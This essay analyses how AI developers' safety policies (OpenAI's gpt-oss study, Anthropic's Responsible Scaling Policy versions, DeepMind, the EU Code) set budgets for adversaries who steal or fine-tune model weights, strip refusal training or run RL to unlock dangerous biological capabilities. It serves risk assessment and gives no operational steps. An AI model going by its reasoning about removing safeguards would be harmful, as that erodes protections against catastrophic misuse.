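With an open model, a hobbyist and a funded group differ mainly in what they can contribute. The hobbyist can remove refusals or run someone else's copy on a rented processor. The funded group can pay for data, experts and long training runs, and the hobbyist can get the result only if the group publishes it. A state has the largest budget but often has a reason to keep the result secret. Testers should therefore treat a modification as a risk from everyone if someone would publish it, and as a risk from the state alone if it would stay secret.

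Someone who steals the weights of a closed model can make the same changes as someone who downloads an open one, but must also spend resources on the theft. If the developer is well protected, the theft may require one of the more capable groups in RAND's tiers. Afterwards, the thief may be the only holder. Publishing the weights would give away a valuable asset and help investigators, so a thief has stronger reasons for secrecy than a hobbyist with a public model. As long as the copy stays secret, the relevant budget is the thief's own, plus that of any buyer or ally. If the weights leak further, it becomes the budget of the most capable person willing to share their changes, as with an open release.

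Stolen weights may also be more capable than any open model. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. A small chance of theft can therefore deserve as much attention as the certain availability of a weaker open model.

### The marginal-risk argument

Developers often defend an open release by arguing that it adds little to what people can already download. On this view, a modification budget matters only if spending it on the new model achieves more than spending it on another one:

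*marginal gain at B = best(new model, B) − best(strongest other available model, B)*

Here "best" means the highest score that a modifier with budget B can reach. If the gain is zero, withholding the model denies it to researchers and companies without making any adversary less capable. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because OpenAI can't intervene after publishing the weights. They concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but did not significantly advance them.

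OpenAI's comparison gave the models different modification budgets. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, and it acknowledges "underestimating their true worst-case capabilities". Similar training would probably have raised the other models' scores, so gpt-oss's true lead was probably smaller than measured. That supports OpenAI's conclusion about marginal risk, but it also suggests that the absolute risk from models already in circulation was higher than anyone had measured.

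The lead varied by test. On the unpublished protocols, which models couldn't have seen in training, gpt-oss did significantly better than its rivals both before and after fine-tuning, but still worse than the expert baseline.

A marginal gain can also vary with the budget. Two models may reach the same score after a million dollars of training, while only one reaches it after ten thousand. A model that is no better than its rivals at the largest budget could therefore still make a capability available to many more people. gpt-oss-120b uses about 5.1 billion parameters per token, so the RL run estimated earlier at $78 for a 32-billion-parameter model would cost about $12. Wallace and colleagues list ease of fine-tuning among the factors they didn't measure.

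The choice of comparison model is another weakness. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, but Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking were released partway through the study. By the marginal standard, these releases made gpt-oss safer to publish, although gpt-oss hadn't changed. Two developers could each justify a release by pointing to the other's model. A closed model is also a poor comparison, even if attackers can bypass its safeguards, because its provider can later fix the vulnerability.

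The most damaging objection is that small steps add up. If every new open model may exceed the best earlier one by 3 points, ten releases can raise the frontier by 30 points while each passes the test. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. A marginal comparison can therefore justify releasing a model that stays below a fixed limit on dangerous capability, but it can't replace the limit. Outsiders can check that a model is below the limit only if the developer publishes it, which OpenAI did not do for gpt-oss.

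## Why one budget cannot fit every adversary

A single figure is attractive for a policy, because a developer can announce it in advance and anyone can check whether a test used it. The argument that no single figure suits every adversary has three premises:

1. Adversaries hold different mixes of money, data, skill and time.
2. These resources replace one another only partly, at rates that depend on the model and the task.
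3. A budget with one number divides models into two groups, those that gain the capability within it and those that don't.

If one adversary can unlock an ability in a model and another can't, any single budget will be wrong for one of them, because it will count the ability as either present for both or absent for both.

Few would dispute that adversaries differ, and any limit divides models into two groups, so the argument depends mostly on how well one resource can replace another. If resources were perfectly interchangeable, we could convert everything an adversary has into one total and compare totals. With Greenblatt's locked models, hundreds of weak demonstrations could not replace a few good ones, which is evidence that resources are not perfectly interchangeable.

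In RL fine-tuning, the amount of compute that demonstrations save can vary widely between tasks. If the target is a 97% chance of at least one success per task, demonstrations that raise a model's success rate from 0.1% to 5% save about 3,500 rollouts. On a task where the model already succeeds 20% of the time, they can save at most 16, a difference of more than 200-fold.

Money looks like the obvious common unit, but prices depend on the buyer. A laboratory might license its records to a drug company for $50,000 and refuse to sell them to a stranger at any price. An accurate budget in dollars needs a separate price list for each adversary:

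*cost of m to adversary a = Σ (amount of resource j that m needs) × (price of j to a)*

Anything an adversary can't obtain has an infinite price for that adversary, so two adversaries with $10,000 each can afford different modifications.

### Three models and three adversaries

In an invented example, three models fail the same test of a dangerous skill for different reasons. The table gives the cheapest modification that would make each one pass, counting only the cost of processors.

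| Model | Reason it fails | Examples or tasks | Specialist text | Processor cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refusal training hides the knowledge | 100 examples | None | $50 |
| B | The knowledge is missing | 150,000 examples | 300 million tokens | $200 |
| C | It rarely succeeds without long RL training | 20 tasks | None | $300,000 |

Limits of 100 examples and $1,000 both look reasonable, but they classify two of the three models differently. A counts as capable under both limits, B only under the $1,000 limit, and C only under the 100-example limit.

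Suppose that three adversaries hold the weights of all three models. A hobbyist has $1,000 and can write 100 examples, but has no specialist text. An employee of a specialist laboratory also has $1,000, plus access to the laboratory's private records, which contain the text needed to unlock Model B. A team has $1 million and good RL engineers, but the laboratory won't sell it the records. The hobbyist can unlock only Model A, the employee can unlock A and B, and the team can unlock A and C.

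| Limit | Counts as capable | Hobbyist | Laboratory employee | Funded team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | A | Correct | Misses B | Misses C |
| $1,000 | A, B | Wrongly adds B | Correct | Wrongly adds B, misses C |
| 100 examples | A, C | Wrongly adds C | Wrongly adds C, misses B | Correct |
| $1 million | A, B, C | Wrongly adds B and C | Wrongly adds C | Wrongly adds B |

Each of the first three limits is correct for only one of the three adversaries, and the last limit is wrong for all of them.

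A better unit wouldn't solve this. For any unit, the models within a limit of B are:

*{ M : cost(M) ≤ B }*

Raising the budget can add models to this group but never remove any, so if two limits use the same unit, the group for the higher limit contains the group for the lower one. But the employee's group is models A and B, the team's is models A and C, and neither contains the other. So no single unit can be right for both adversaries, even if each has its own limit and the unit is a weighted total of examples, tokens and dollars.

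One unit works when adversaries can be ranked so that each can unlock everything that those below it can. Limits of $100 and $1,000 would be correct for the hobbyist and the employee, because the employee can unlock everything that the hobbyist can. Real adversaries may be closer to such a ranking than the invented ones, since an intelligence service can probably do whatever a hobbyist can. Exceptions seem most likely among medium-sized groups, where one has money and another has data, but nobody seems to have measured how common they are.

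### Testing everyone with the largest budget

Access to the weights includes the weaker forms of access, so a developer could test every model with the largest budget that any adversary has. Any mistake would be on the side of caution. If a model still failed to show the capability, the developer could stop testing, because it would also fail with smaller budgets.

A large budget is useful for that kind of screening, although a failed search is still weak evidence that a model lacks the capability. The problem arises with models that do show the capability.

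The ordering of access compares what the same person could do with more or less access, not what different people could do. The hobbyist can't unlock Model B even with the weights, while the laboratory employee might unlock it through a fine-tuning service that accepted the data. To cover everyone, the largest budget has to combine the most money, the best data and the most skill. In the example, someone with both $1 million and the private records can unlock all three models, but none of the three adversaries can unlock them all.

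The number of models that would count as dangerous depends on the size of the largest budget. If that budget matches the resources of a state that can train a leading model from scratch, nearly every model counts, because the budget itself supplies the capability. A large but capped budget can still distinguish dangerous models from others if the score that counts as dangerous is high enough. In its gpt-oss study, for example, OpenAI used a capped budget and concluded that the model stayed below its "High" level.

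A test at the largest budget gives A, B and C the same label, although a company that wants to offer them for fine-tuning should treat them differently. For A, it needs to screen even small training sets and test the fine-tuned models. For B, it can look for large volumes of specialist text. For C, it can limit the length of RL jobs. To choose these measures, the company needs to know what each modification requires, which the test doesn't show.

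OpenAI faced a similar problem with its risk levels. It originally had four (Low, Medium, High and Critical) and later kept only High and Critical. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* notes that every decent model would reach at least Medium by then, and that everyone had agreed Medium models were acceptable to release. The level no longer affected any decision. The commentary still considers the change a loss, because the lower levels helped people compare models. A developer deciding what to release needs a level that some models don't reach, though one that nearly all models reach can still be useful for describing them.

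The case for the largest budget is much stronger when a developer publishes the weights, because people can share unlocked copies and train one another's copies further. A model that needs both private records and long RL training could then get each from a different group. A developer who plans to publish weights should therefore test with close to the combined resources of everyone likely to share, capped below the cost of training a substitute. A developer who keeps the weights private doesn't have this reason to combine different groups' resources.

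### Anthropic's rule from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) set one modification budget for every adversary. It defined a series of AI safety levels, each with stricter precautions than the last. A model belonged to the third level, ASL-3, if it already had certain dangerous capabilities or could gain them through further work costing "less than 1% of the total training cost". That work could include fine-tuning, tools, scaffolding and better prompts, using the best techniques Anthropic knew of. Capabilities counted as dangerous if they substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or were early signs that the model could copy itself and operate on its own.

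"Training cost" could mean money or compute, and a later summary by Anthropic describes the rule as 1% of compute. In either unit, the allowance grows with the original training run. If Model C had cost $10 million to train, the allowance would be $100,000 and the model would fall outside ASL-3, but at a training cost of $50 million, the allowance would be $500,000 and the same model would fall inside.

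Anthropic chose the rule with stolen weights in mind. It expected that a thief could almost certainly remove refusal training by fine-tuning within the 1% budget, so it treated refusals as irrelevant to a model's level. The rule was meant to describe a model's knowledge and abilities, whether or not the model refused requests.

Even in 2023, Anthropic's policy used the 1% budget to classify a model and other budgets, closer to hours of skilled work, to decide who could use it. Before releasing an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would have experts attack it with its refusals and misuse detection in place. It expected this to take at least "many dozens of hours" per subject, and required separate tests for each kind of access, such as a fine-tuning service or published weights. It warned that a model might be unable to pass if people could fine-tune it without supervision.

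Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) dropped the 1% budget. Testers now had to show that they couldn't get sufficiently useful results from a model when "given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". They had to assume that attackers might steal the weights, so they also had to test versions without safety training. At a minimum, they would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. Anthropic explained that specific methods can become outdated as research advances, so it preferred a general requirement that testing match the expected efforts of potential adversaries.

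The new wording fits different attackers better, but it leaves the size of the budget to the testers' judgement. As guidance, Anthropic said the tests had to allow for advances in techniques available to "a moderately resourced group", a term that excluded large amounts of custom infrastructure and confidential information. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it assumed attackers with funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start. That is close to a labour budget, except that the amount of funding is unspecified and the year covers the whole weapons project, not just work on the model.

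The 2024 policy also required new tests after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their effect.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the phrase about realistic attackers and set separate weapons thresholds for people with basic technical training and for moderately resourced state programmes. It also listed the thieves that its ASL-3 security should stop, including criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate spies. It left out both state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and about ten other groups with state-level resources. Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This is the opposite of testing with the largest budget, because it leaves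 out the best-equipped modifiers.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect in February. In it, the company says it can't specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks for a strong argument that the risk is low, and admits that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good one. The thresholds still name actors, such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" for new chemical and biological weapons.

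Anthropic revised that threshold in May. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the threshold concerns a well-resourced team that could use the model in place of a scarce, world-leading specialist. The policy's example is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international programmes. Anthropic says it means teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors".

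This describes an adversary much more fully than "realistic attackers" does, and it lists money and skill separately. But it describes the people who would use the model's help, and the threshold doesn't limit how far they may modify the model first. A team with millions of dollars could spend $1,000 or $1 million on fine-tuning, and whether Model C would pass or fail the definition depends on the amount.

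### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU

The same gap between user and modifier appears in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Its High level for biology concerns help given to novices, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches the Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. These definitions identify the person who receives the help. That person usually also has to get past the safeguards if the model is hosted, but somebody else may have already removed them if the model is open.

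OpenAI has long accepted that testing the released model may not be enough. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an earlier version, noted that fine-tuning and other specialised improvements may draw out more of a model's capabilities. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, treats the result of a single round of elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". OpenAI adds safety margins and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out.

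The Code calls for developers to match their elicitation to what misuse actors could do. Like Anthropic's 2024 wording, this ties the budget to an adversary without setting an amount.

Google DeepMind has called the right amount of elicitation an open question. In the company's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) start from the inference that if a company's own testers can't misuse a model, outsiders can't either. They warn that this inference needs support, because a bad actor may put in much more effort than the company did. To address this, they propose giving the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or weaker settings for the filters.

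These advantages replace hours of work with information, so they again raise the question of exchange rates. Knowing exactly how a filter works might save an attacker 10 hours or 1,000, depending on the filter. Shah and colleagues say that testing can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

### Three remedies

A developer can give each adversary a separate budget. The definition then becomes:

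*M has capability T for adversary a if some modification m that a can carry out uses at most B(a, j) of every resource j and reaches the threshold score.*

Here B(a, j) is the amount of resource j that adversary a has. The modification has to fit within every limit, so the employee's $1,000 can't make up for missing engineers, and the team's $1 million can't make up for missing records. In the three-model example, this definition is correct for all three adversaries.

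One test can cover several adversaries, so three adversaries don't require three times the testing. If testers unlock a model with the hobbyist's resources, anyone who has at least as much of every resource can do the same. Testers can also record what each attempt used and later compare it with each adversary's limits.

The weakness of this remedy is that somebody has to choose the adversaries, and a developer may choose convenient ones. The gpt-oss study left out METR's biology start-up. Vague descriptions cause a related problem. SB 1047 refers to "third-party experts" and Anthropic to "realistic attackers", but a tester cannot tell from either phrase when to stop.

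Another remedy is to set no limit and report the resources each successful modification used, in several units. For Model B, the entry would be 300 million tokens of specialist text and $200 of processor time. Readers can then compare these amounts with the resources of any adversary that worries them, including one the developer overlooked.

The report should list everything each modification requires, not just the lowest amount of each resource across all modifications. Suppose the testers also find a way to unlock B without specialist text, by spending $2 million on RL. The lowest amounts would then be no specialist text and $200, which looks within a hobbyist's reach, although no known modification combines the two. The testers can leave out a modification only if another one works with no more of any resource.

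Reporting the cost of modifying a model also gives developers a reason to test less thoroughly, since a model looks better protected when testers miss a cheap modification. Using outside testers would help, as would publishing the hours, skills and failed attempts behind each figure. Even with accurate figures, a developer would still need a threshold for deciding whether to release a model.

The remaining remedy keeps one fixed budget and adds a safety margin k:

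*count the capability as present if E(M, T) ≤ k × B*

A safety margin allows for errors in the budget's own unit, such as a fall in processor prices or a somewhat better attack. With a limit of $1,000 and a tenfold margin, Model A would still count as capable if its modification turned out to cost $5,000.

A margin helps much less with differences in kind. The $1,000 limit would need a margin of 300 to include Model C, and the limit of 100 examples would need a margin of 1,500 to include Model B. With margins that large, each limit admits all three models and has the same problem as the largest budget.

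Anthropic's early policy shows that a margin can also be hard to establish. In 2023, Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning with a sixfold buffer before a model became dangerous. The buffer applied to the model's own training, not to the attacker's 1%, and was measured in effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra compute. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so a sixfold buffer would leave room for training to continue during the tests.

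The web page for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes the company's review of the policy's first year. In one field, Anthropic hadn't designed its tests to establish the buffer because its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence, so it relied on observations and rough estimates. Some tests had also omitted basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be small. The 2024 policy replaced the sixfold figure, which had implied more precision than anyone could yet achieve, with informal forecasts.

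| Remedy | Clarity | Resistance to gaming | Fit to different adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for each adversary | Moderate, if each entry has an amount | Weak if the developer chooses the adversaries alone | Good |
| Reported costs in several units | Clear figures but no decision | Weak if the developer does the only search | Good, but readers have to apply the figures |
| A fixed budget with a margin | High | Mixed | Poor |

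The fixed budget gets a mixed rating for gaming. If the number is announced in advance, a developer can't quietly change it after seeing a bad result, which is an advantage over "realistic attackers". But the developer can build a safeguard that just withstands the announced test, as happened to some extent with TAR.

Fixed numbers are best for deciding whom a rule covers, because a company needs to know its legal duties before it starts training. The EU's one-third criterion and SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold are examples. A fixed number can also trigger testing without deciding the result.

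Separate budgets seem best for the release decision, because a release changes what particular people can do. There don't need to be many. A developer that hosts its model might use one budget for a skilled criminal with several accounts, one for a customer with specialist data and one for someone who steals the model. Each budget needs amounts, a date and a list of permitted methods, all of which the developer should set before testing begins.

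Publishing the cost of each successful modification alongside the decision would make the choice of adversaries easier to challenge. If METR or a government institute thinks the developer has left out an adversary, it can compare that adversary's resources with the published costs. If those resources cover at least one of the modifications, that would show the developer had missed a real danger. If not, the critics still need to check whether the testers tried the methods this adversary would use.
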